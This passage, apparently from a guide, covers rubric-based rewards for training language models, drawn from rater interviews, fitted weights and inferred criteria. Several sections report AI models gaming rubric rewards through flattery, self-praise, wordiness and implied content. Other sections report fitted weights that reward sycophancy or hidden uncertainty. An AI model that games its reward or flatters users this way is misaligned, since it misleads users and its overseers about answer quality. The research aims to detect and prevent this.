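The developer then tries the questions on people who took no part in the interviews. Suppose the rater, another tenant and a model judge each place 40 new answers on the scale. The other tenant gives the same level as the rater for 31 answers, and the model does so for 22. In half of its 18 errors, the model treats advice such as "next time, take photographs on the day you leave" as blame, while the rater considers it a useful tip. The developer adds a note that advice for next time does not count as blame, with the photographs sentence as an example, and repeats the test on another 40 answers.

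Model judges tend to do better on yes-or-no criteria than on graded ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with human labels. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and chatbots' medical replies, the models were right 70 to 80% of the time. On graded criteria for learners' essays, they matched the human level only 14 to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. On one set of assistant replies, the models matched the human labels 39 to 55% of the time, while giving every reply the same level would have matched them 60% of the time.

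There are more ways to be wrong on a graded scale, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The models also saw no examples, whereas the human raters had worked from each dataset's own instructions, so examples for each level might help. Most of the models' ratings were lower on average than people's, and a developer can correct a constant difference by comparing a sample with the rater's own levels.

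Asking another model to check the verdicts is a poor substitute for asking people. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two classifiers, which output probabilities instead of text. On the classifiers' most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how difficult the judgement is. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 judgements about whether an answer met a single criterion. On the easier ones, small judge models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 64% and 82%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easier judgements but 56% on the harder ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on the harder ones and o3 scored 85%, although o3 had helped to decide the correct verdicts.

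Small models may hold more information about a criterion than their written verdicts show. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a small model's internal activity. On science answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the probe scored 0.84. But the labels came from GPT-4o, so the result shows that a small model can imitate a larger one.

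A developer could train the same kind of probe on raters' own judgements. The probe reached 0.81 with 100 training questions, or about 1,500 labels. At a minute per label and €12 an hour, paying raters for those labels would cost €300. The probe had to learn many criteria, so a single construct might need fewer labels.

### The score and the predicted choice

With a scale for each construct, the developer can calculate an overall score for any answer:

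r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x, y)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *k* numbers the criteria. The answer's score on criterion *k* is sₖ(x, y), and that criterion's weight is wₖ. Σₖ means the sum over all criteria, and the total, r(x, y), is the reward.

The same weights predict which of two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, a rater will choose:

P(*y*₁ preferred) = σ(Σₖ wₖ (sₖ₁ − sₖ₂))

P is a probability, and sₖ₁ and sₖ₂ are the two answers' scores on criterion *k*. The function σ turns any number *z* into the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is about 2.718. A reward model trained on preference pairs uses the same rule, but this formula shows which criteria produced the difference.

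Suppose the tenant's rater says that her three constructs matter equally, and the developer gives each a stated weight of 0.3. The developer can also record the rater's choices between many pairs of answers and use logistic regression to find the weights that make those choices most likely. These are called fitted weights, and the ones in the table are illustrative.

| Criterion | A | C | Difference | Stated weight | Fitted weight |
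|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats me as an equal | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| tells me the next step | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| says what it does not know | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| *weighted sum of differences* | | | | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| *chance that she prefers A* | | | | 57% | 90% |

The gap between 57% and 90% depends partly on the size of the weights. Saying that three things matter equally doesn't determine whether each weight is 0.3 or 0.6, and weights of 0.6 would give 65%. The developer therefore needs some recorded choices to set the scale, even when using stated weights.

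The order of the answers matters more for training. Some common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. With the stated weights, C scores 3.0 and the six answers average 2.7, so training would make answers like C more likely. With the fitted weights, C scores 1.7 and the average is 2.4, so training would make them less likely.

### Stated or fitted weights

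Because the fitted weight is −0.1, an answer that hides gaps in the model's knowledge gets a higher reward. The rater said she wanted the opposite. The developer should check whether the negative weight is real before deciding whether to follow it or the rater's stated preference.

The grid gives some reason to doubt it. C and F have the same ratings for treating her as an equal and telling her the next step, but C is more candid about its uncertainty, and she liked it slightly more (3 against 2). The fitted weights predict that she would like F more. The grid also couldn't separate her dislike of hedging from her dislike of lectures, so the developer needs more pairs that differ only in candour.

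Gaebler and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger rubric. They had language models rank answers with the constitution as a guide, then used the rankings to fit weights for the 89 criteria that varied enough in their experiments. For Google's Gemma model, the fitted weight rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The weights came from models' rankings rather than people's choices, but they show how a preference can contradict the text meant to guide it.

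Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see that it was being rewarded and penalise it instead. They picked the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt and trained the model on those. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it, even for types of text left out of training. The results were similar in another version, where the researchers prevented desirable behaviours from getting negative weights and undesirable ones from getting positive weights.

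The same restriction has little effect in the tenant's case. Raising the weight for candour from −0.1 to 0 reduces the predicted chance that she prefers A from 90% to 87%. At 0.3, the chance is still 73%. C would become the more likely choice only if the weight exceeded 0.63.

Suppose more testing shows that she does prefer answers that hide doubt. One reason to follow her choices is that a list of caveats may get in her way. But she chose based on how the answers read, before she could see how well they served her, which is a reason to follow what she said instead. If B's promise that the money will come back is wrong, she will find out weeks later, when she can't pay the rent.

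Fitted weights therefore suit tone and layout, which mostly affect the reader at the time. Where the harm comes later, a developer should have a good reason before training on a negative fitted weight for something the rater says she values. The developer can show her the conflict and ask which weight she wants the system to use.

Who else will use the system also matters. One tenant may reasonably choose an assistant that leaves out caveats for her, but if her choices help train a model for everyone, they also remove caveats for people who want them. A developer who only needs to predict which answers people will pick can use the fitted weights unchanged.

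### Training on rubrics so far

HealthBench was an early source of expert criteria for this kind of training. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) then used such criteria as a reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, training a small model on some of HealthBench's conversations and testing it on 1,000 others.

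| What the judge used during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| no rubric, one overall rating | 23.9% |
| no rubric, one overall rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

A model given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. This suggests that medical knowledge matters more than who writes the rubric. However, the test uses physicians' criteria, so it can't show whether patients would prefer the resulting answers.

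A generic list of criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Elicited constructs may have the same weakness, because they usually apply to many prompts. "Tells me the next step" can remain the general criterion, but the developer needs to specify what counts as a next step for each prompt. For the deposit, it might be asking for an itemised list of deductions.

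In one of their methods, Gunjal and colleagues set numerical weights by hand, from 1.0 for essential criteria to 0.3 for optional ones. In their most successful method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score without a formula. Removing the importance labels made little difference (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them). Weights matter most when answers that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on another, as with A and C. If one answer is better on every criterion, any positive weights will favour it.

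Training on rubrics has since spread beyond research. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe rubric-like criteria in their models' training or data. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao warn that a formal rubric can make a developer's biases look like objective standards, and call for the people affected to help write the criteria.

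### Loosely worded criteria

Training against a rubric favors wording that earns credit, whether or not the answer meets the criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and used three leading models to check the judge's verdicts. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

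A third of the wrong credits came from criteria with two requirements, where the answer met only one. Judges also gave credit for content that an answer only implied, or for being on the right topic without making the required point. The criterion from the earlier ladder, that an answer names an action, who to contact and a date, could lead to the first error, so the developer should split it into three criteria.

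Even with the strong judge, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

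Grid constructs might help here, because each has an opposite pole. A rater who likes being treated as an equal has also said that she dislikes being lectured, so the rubric can reward the first and penalise the second. But raters can name only the faults they notice, and nobody has tested whether rubrics based on grids lead to more accurate or concise answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways models exploit rubrics. If the criterion were only "treats the tenant as an equal", an answer might earn credit for including a statement of respect for her. The four questions make this harder because they are about blame, duties and reasons.

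*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to score well with the judge. The method suits long rubrics better than a rater's three constructs, since dropping one would ignore a third of what she asked for.

The developer also has to keep checking new outputs, because a criterion can change in meaning during training even if its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao propose having the judge rescore a fixed set of answers at intervals. They define drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new scores and the original ones. They have not tested the measure, and it cannot detect a fault that appears only in the model's newer answers. The original raters should therefore also score some recent answers and say whether anything bothers them that the rubric doesn't cover.

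### What raters cannot see

Answer B shows the main limit of a rubric built only from this rater's constructs. With the fitted weights, B ties with A for the highest reward (3.9), although it promises that the money will come back. The rater cannot tell whether that is true, and none of her constructs penalises a false promise. Interviewing more tenants would not fix this if they know no more about housing law than she does.

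A housing lawyer can supply the missing criterion, such as "promises an outcome that the law does not guarantee". One option is to give accuracy a weight. Suppose accuracy is scored as 0 or 1 and only B is wrong. Accuracy would need a weight above 3.4 for all five other answers to beat B, because the lowest-scoring answer, D, has a reward of only 0.5. With a lower weight, a pleasant tone can make up for a legal error.

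The alternative is a gate, where an answer must pass the accuracy and safety criteria before its other scores count. Yu and colleagues use a similar rule to select good answers as training examples. Whatever its total score, an answer may fall short on only one essential criterion, and only slightly. A gate suits serious errors because averages can hide them. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still a third lower.

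If every answer to a prompt fails a gate during training, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The developer may need to give partial credit early on, or include some correct answers written by people.

Some evidence supports mixing kinds of criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which using checkable answers for problems with a definite solution and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. The study didn't use elicited criteria, but the same division makes sense for the tenant. Experts and automatic checks can cover the law and the arithmetic, and her constructs can cover whether she can use the answer.

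Flattery is harder to divide this way because raters may notice it and still like it. Yu and Rau's participants recognised excessive praise when asked about it, and trusted it less than moderate support. But a tenant who has just lost her deposit may choose the answer that says she did everything right. Researchers can supply a criterion for whether the answer would change if she had told the story differently, but a rater who reads only the original answer can't judge this. To test for sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's opinion from the prompt, generate new answers and check whether the substance changes.

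### Separate rubrics for different groups

Raters who see the same qualities may still weight them differently. Suppose one group of tenants has the fitted weights above and therefore prefers A to C 90% of the time. Another group worries more about costly mistakes, so its weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and it prefers A only 27% of the time. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a 65% chance of preferring A. A model trained on that average would move towards A for everyone, although most of the second group prefer C.

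With separate rubrics, the developer can train a version for each group or let users choose how much uncertainty they want to see. The accuracy and safety criteria should be the same for everyone, since no group benefits from wrong legal advice. Each group also needs enough recorded choices to fit its own weights. If a group has too few, it is safer to use stated weights and use the group's choices only to set the scale.

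Separate rubrics also make it easier to tell each group what it wants to hear. Gaebler and colleagues raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones by the same amount. The trained models became more conservative, even on topics left out of training. The developer should therefore decide in advance which weights groups may change. Groups could reasonably change the weights for tone and length, but not for the factual content of an answer about rent law.

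### A comparison of elicited, written and inferred rubrics

No published reward model appears to use constructs from repertory grids or ladders. Aithal and colleagues' laddering system produces design requirements for software screens, and nobody had trained a model on the moral graph when its paper appeared. We therefore do not know whether eliciting constructs leads to a better reward than simpler methods do.

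Finding out would require comparing three rubrics on the same outputs with the same raters. One would come from grid and laddering interviews. Designers would write another without seeing the interviews. A model would infer the third from raters' recorded choices, as in *OpenRubrics* (2025), which derives criteria by contrasting better and worse answers. *RubricBench* (2026) covers part of this design by testing the same judges with no rubric, with rubrics they generate themselves and with rubrics written by people. It has no rubric based on interviews with the raters whose choices the rubric predicts.

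Suppose 30 tenants each choose the answer they prefer from each of 100 pairs, then take part in a grid interview. The developer uses half of each tenant's choices to infer one rubric and to fit weights for all three rubrics, and keeps the other half for testing. Each rubric has the same number of criteria and uses the same model judge, so that a longer list or a better judge doesn't decide the result. A judge with no rubric provides a baseline.

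This gives 1,500 test choices. If the elicited rubric predicts 70% of them and the designers' rubric 66%, and only one rubric is right on 30% of pairs, a study of this size would detect the difference about 80% of the time. That assumes the choices are independent, but choices by the same tenant tend to be alike, so the study would need more tenants. At three minutes per pair and 90 minutes per interview, paying 30 tenants €12 an hour would cost €2,340, before staff time.

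The comparison should also cover training, because a rubric that predicts choices well may still train a worse model. Xie and colleagues found that probes in larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o's labels, but the best training results came from the probe in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Models trained with its reward scored 0.64 on the science rubrics, compared with 0.51 for models trained with the most accurate probe, which was in an 8-billion-parameter model.

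The developer should therefore train three copies of the same model, one with each rubric, and have new tenants compare the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which. Housing lawyers should count the legal errors separately. A fourth copy, trained with both the elicited rubric and the lawyers' criteria, would show whether adding those criteria makes the answers less useful to tenants. If tenants prefer the answers from the copy trained with the elicited rubric, but those answers contain more legal errors, the interviews have improved the part of the answer that tenants can judge, and the lawyers' criteria are still necessary.

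## Comparing with rubrics inferred from preference data

A developer with thousands of recorded choices may not need to interview raters, because a language model can compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones and infer criteria that explain the choices. This method is the main alternative to repertory grids and laddering, and a strong one. Companies often have the data already, because they collect preference pairs to train their models, and a language model can read far more pairs than an interviewer could discuss. Raters don't have to explain themselves, which avoids the problems with self-report. The method can also reveal preferences that raters don't notice or wouldn't admit to, such as a liking for answers that agree with them.

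### From choices to a rubric

The basic procedure is to propose criteria, test them and merge similar ones. Suppose the tenant's rater chose answer A over answer C. Given both answers and her choice, a model might propose that a good answer avoids blaming the tenant, includes a draft email or sounds confident. A judge who doesn't know her choice then compares A and C on each criterion, and the developer drops any criterion that favors C. All three favor A, so the developer needs other pairs to distinguish between them. After many pairs, the model merges near-duplicates, and the remaining criteria form a rubric for scoring new answers.

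*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) follows this procedure closely for AI-generated images. A model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair of images, checks whether each one leads to the recorded choice, and rewrites or discards those that fail. It then merges the rest into one rubric for the whole task.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before writing criteria, in which a model assesses each answer separately and must quote the words in the request and the answer that support each point. The model then writes a short rubric from the differences between the answers. The researchers keep the rubric only if it reproduces the choice in the preference data. They used 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write such rubrics.

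Other methods train the judge as well as the rubric writer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternate between training the two. The writer receives only the prompt and is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to the recorded choice. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, sample 16 rubrics per pair and measure how far each one moves a judge towards or away from the recorded choice. They use the most helpful and most misleading rubrics to train the writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to recognise misleading ones. If the judge considers a new rubric misleading, it decides without a rubric.

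All four methods improved accuracy on benchmarks that test how often a judge picks the output labelled as better.

| Method | One rubric for | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | a whole task | GPT-5 judging images, without and with the rubric | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | each pair of answers | best rival judge and their own 8-billion-parameter judge, three benchmarks | 85.2% → 87.0% |
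| Kawabata and Sugawara | each pair of answers | Qwen3-8B trained without rubrics and with their method, four benchmarks | 74.7% → 78.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | each prompt | earlier judges and their own, nine benchmarks | average gain of 4.7% |

The rubrics also helped in training. An image generator trained with the rubric from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* as its reward improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts. In Kawabata and Sugawara's study, a model trained with their judge had a length-corrected win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, compared with 19% when trained with a judge without rubrics.

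A rubric can do all this without containing any criteria a rater would recognise. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes its criteria as a way to bring out the model's own "internalized preference knowledge". The recorded choices mainly filter the model's existing criteria for good images.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A rubric can also make a judge worse. Kawabata and Sugawara had two small models write their own rubrics for the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer is better presented than the right one. They had GPT-5 rate the rubrics from 1 to 5, then compared high-rated and low-rated ones on 300 pairs, where guessing would get half right.

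| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Rubrics picked at random made almost no difference on average, and most barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. The gap between good and bad rubrics is partly built in, because GPT-5 rated each rubric on how well it distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. A developer couldn't rate rubrics this way for new pairs that have no recorded choice. Even so, the figures show that rubrics can influence judges and bad ones can mislead them.

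Training the writer and the judge reduced the problem but didn't remove the need for good criteria. For Qwen3-8B, the trained system did as well as a judge using rubrics from a model four times its size. For the weaker Tulu3-8B, it averaged 58.3% across the four benchmarks, compared with 70.4% using rubrics from the larger model. An elicited rubric could also mislead a judge, so a developer should test the judge with and without it on the same choices.

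### What preference datasets reveal

Some methods aim to describe the people who made the choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles. They start from the judgements and look for the principles. A model proposes several principles for each pair of answers, and a program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The model then tests each remaining principle on all the pairs. The researchers drop principles that don't help reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

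The method can find preferences that differ from the model's default judgments. Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices in a dataset and inferred principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed ones on 66% of new pairs when it was given the principles, and on 27% without them.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for differences between two models' answers. GPT-4o reads a few pairs of answers at a time and proposes two-ended contrasts, such as "formal / friendly", that look much like Kelly's constructs. Two judges place each pair on every contrast, and the researchers drop contrasts on which the judges rarely agree or the models hardly differ. GPT-4o then looks for new contrasts in the pairs that the existing contrasts fail to explain.

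In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract features from pairs of answers before asking a language model to name them. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. GPT-5 then names each feature from five pairs in which that feature is strong, and another model checks the name on 300 further pairs. Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

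Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. They include users' comparisons of two models' answers on the site LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) and Reddit comments with their votes. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
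| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Interviews could easily miss the preference against refusals. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and users chose the answer that complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test, with no loss in its other abilities.

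Preferences also differ between datasets. Jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena. A single rubric inferred from a mixture of these datasets might not describe the preferences of any of the groups who made the choices.

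Differences can also depend on the task. Dunlap and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users liked humour and emotional expression in answers to writing and general chat prompts, but not in answers about science and coding. The researchers suggest that such preferences help explain why users rated Llama-3-70B about as highly as models that beat it on standard tests. Its answers were funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics.

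The methods can also suggest explanations for earlier results. Kirk and colleagues reported that participants in different regions ranked some models unusually high or low in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues inferred principles suggesting that one group liked Mistral-7b because it was concise, while another disliked Llama-2-7b because they wanted more detail. But they inferred these principles from sets of 30 and 80 pairs and kept none for testing, so the explanations are hypotheses to ask participants about.

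### Whether the criteria are the raters' own

Different rubrics can predict the same choices. The invented grid of six answers to the tenant gives 14 pairs, leaving out the pair C and E, which the rater liked equally. Suppose she always chooses the answer she liked more. "Treats me as an equal" favours her choice in 12 pairs and is tied in the other two. "Tells me the next step" favours it in 11 pairs and "sounds sure of everything" in 10. In nine pairs, all three favour her choice, so those pairs alone can't show which one mattered to her. A model given only those nine might produce a rubric that rewards confidence, although she said she prefers answers that admit what they don't know.

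Real data show the same problem. Liu and colleagues took an existing dataset in which most rubrics had at least seven criteria, deleted a few of the criteria at random and retrained the judge. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. Dunlap and colleagues' contrasts predicted about 61% of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, as did ten common contrasts that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Their method can also give different contrasts on each run. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that they cannot show whether the raters used any of them.

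Inference is especially weak when the data come from one person. Findeis and colleagues wrote three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, based on nine choices by one and 12 by the other. Each set fitted its own user's choices better than the other user's. But a criterion unrelated to someone's choices still has a 9% chance of matching at least seven out of nine. If a model tests 100 such criteria, about nine will match that well by chance.

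Inferred principles can also be worded in ways that raters wouldn't use. One principle that Findeis and colleagues tested favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and it matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena. Hardly anyone would give this as their reason for choosing an answer. A rater who preferred the longer answer would probably call it thorough. The model correctly identified that length matters but described it as someone who dislikes long answers would.

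A model can also misidentify the quality people are judging. The figure of −34 for sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset probably reflects people rejecting irrelevant advice, since Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the people placed themselves on the left or in the centre politically. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability rather than irrelevance might do so even when someone asks about it.

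Some evidence suggests that inferred criteria overlap with people's own reasons. Movva and colleagues compared their features with 5,000 explanations that raters had written for their choices. Their method had not used these explanations. A model judge matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the features that applied to the pair of responses. It also matched 33.3% to features picked at random from those that didn't apply, so many of the matches are probably coincidences. The explanations were often brief, which may account for some of the failures to match.

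Dunlap and colleagues made a similar comparison with ten differences that 200 people had noted between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. Their method found most of the ten, including formality and the use of disclaimers. It missed that ChatGPT might make up facts, and that ChatGPT answered only the literal question where people picked up hidden meanings. These are serious omissions for a rubric. Dunlap and colleagues attribute them to the model that proposed the contrasts, which had the same weaknesses.

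Recorded choices also leave out how sure people were. A rater who has to pick A or C may find them equally good, or she may be torn because A treats her better and C is more candid. The dataset records the same choice in both cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows mathematically that forced choices erase the thresholds that separate indifference and conflict from a clear preference. Giving raters the options "no real difference" and "I'm torn" would preserve some of this information without an interview.

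### Engineers' criteria and a model's criteria for code

The closest thing to a direct comparison of human and inferred criteria comes from programming. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets in which developers had chosen between two pieces of AI-written code. The datasets cover automatic completions, edits to highlighted code, and chat answers, respectively. Three engineers reviewed 30 examples from each dataset and explained their preferences in detail, and a model turned their explanations into general criteria. GPT-4o also proposed criteria from 90 examples per dataset, without seeing the explanations.

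A model then merged the two lists into ten criteria for each dataset. Mittal and colleagues marked whether each criterion came from the engineers, GPT-4o or both, but they tested only the merged lists. The study therefore can't show whether the engineers' criteria predicted developers' choices better than GPT-4o's did.

Any difference between the two original lists would be hard to interpret anyway. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid obvious criteria such as clarity and conciseness, while the instructions for summarising the engineers' comments gave conciseness as an example of what to look for. All three final lists include conciseness. The engineers' criteria are also listed in a model's words rather than their own.

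The engineers had not made the original choices. Their majority preference matched the developer's choice in 83% of the completions, 70% of the chat answers and 67% of the edits, so in a third of the edits they were explaining a preference that the developer didn't have. Of the 16 themes in the merged lists, 11 correspond to established standards of code quality, such as correct syntax and error handling. Engineers and models could agree on these standards without either having identified what a particular developer wanted.

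The study is more informative about model judges. Mittal and colleagues estimated how much weight developers and 13 judges gave to each criterion, and found eight on which the judges differed clearly from the developers. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code, and less to details specific to the problem. For completions, they gave less weight to code that is explicit and easy to follow. Even the best judges beat guessing by only 6 to 18 percentage points, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two options were swapped. A judge decides which criteria stay in an inferred rubric, so if it assesses clarity poorly, it may discard that criterion even though developers care about it.

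In a fairer comparison, researchers would ask developers for their reasons as they choose, give GPT-4o the same examples with neutral instructions, and test each list separately on new choices by the same developers.

### Using each approach to check the other

A developer with both interviews and recorded choices can use inferred criteria to find gaps in a rater's grid. Once the rater has finished naming her own constructs, the interviewer should show her two answers that differ on an inferred criterion missing from her grid, and ask how they differ before revealing the model's wording. If she recognises the difference but calls it something else, the rubric should use her words.

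Some raters will agree to any sensible criterion, so the interviewer should mix in a few that don't predict their choices. If a rater accepts those just as readily, her agreement with the inferred criteria means little. She may also say that an inferred criterion doesn't matter to her even though it predicts her choices well. The criterion may be a stand-in for something else, as sustainability was for irrelevance, or it may be a habit she would rather the system didn't learn. The interviewer can show her several of the choices and ask which explanation fits.

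Elicited constructs can in turn be tested on a large dataset. Movva and colleagues had a model judge compare the answers in 10,000 pairs per dataset on features the researchers had selected. A developer could do the same with "lectures me / treats me as an equal". Suppose the answers differ on this construct in only 5% of the pairs, which is still 500 pairs. If people chose the answer that treats them as an equal in 55% of those, a result at least this far from an even split would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The 10% cutoff that Findeis and colleagues use would have removed this construct before it could be examined.

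A construct that fails this test may still matter to a minority of raters, and datasets that record who made each choice can help show whether it does. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs do much worse than answers with bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. A construct can also fail because the answers in the dataset hardly differ on it. Checking for this doesn't require raters' choices, so a developer can use the same method to find varied answers for a grid before the first interview.

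If two criteria explain the existing choices equally well, the developer can collect new choices between answers that the criteria rank differently. In the tenant's grid, "treats me as an equal" favours answer A, while "tells me the next step" and "sounds sure of everything" both favour answer B. The rater preferred A. One pair proves little, but the developer would learn more from 20 such pairs than from 100 in which every criterion favours the same answer.

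Raters can also make choices and give reasons in one sitting. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which of two examples they prefer and which features mattered. Someone who says they prefer a mushroom because of its colour and shape has also hinted that its weight doesn't matter to them. For AI answers, the features could be the rater's own constructs. After each choice, she would tick the constructs that influenced her, and a program would use both the ticks and the choices to estimate how much each construct matters to her.

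A developer can also fix the broad dimensions and leave the detailed criteria to a model. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses three dimensions to judge a chatbot's emotional support: understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. At each turn of the conversation, a model writes the detailed criteria and sets the weights afresh, which it learned to do partly from 2,800 pairs that people had judged. The three dimensions come from earlier research, but they could instead come from grid interviews with people who use such chatbots. The model would then work out how each of the users' constructs applies to a particular conversation, which would be too much to ask of the users in an interview.
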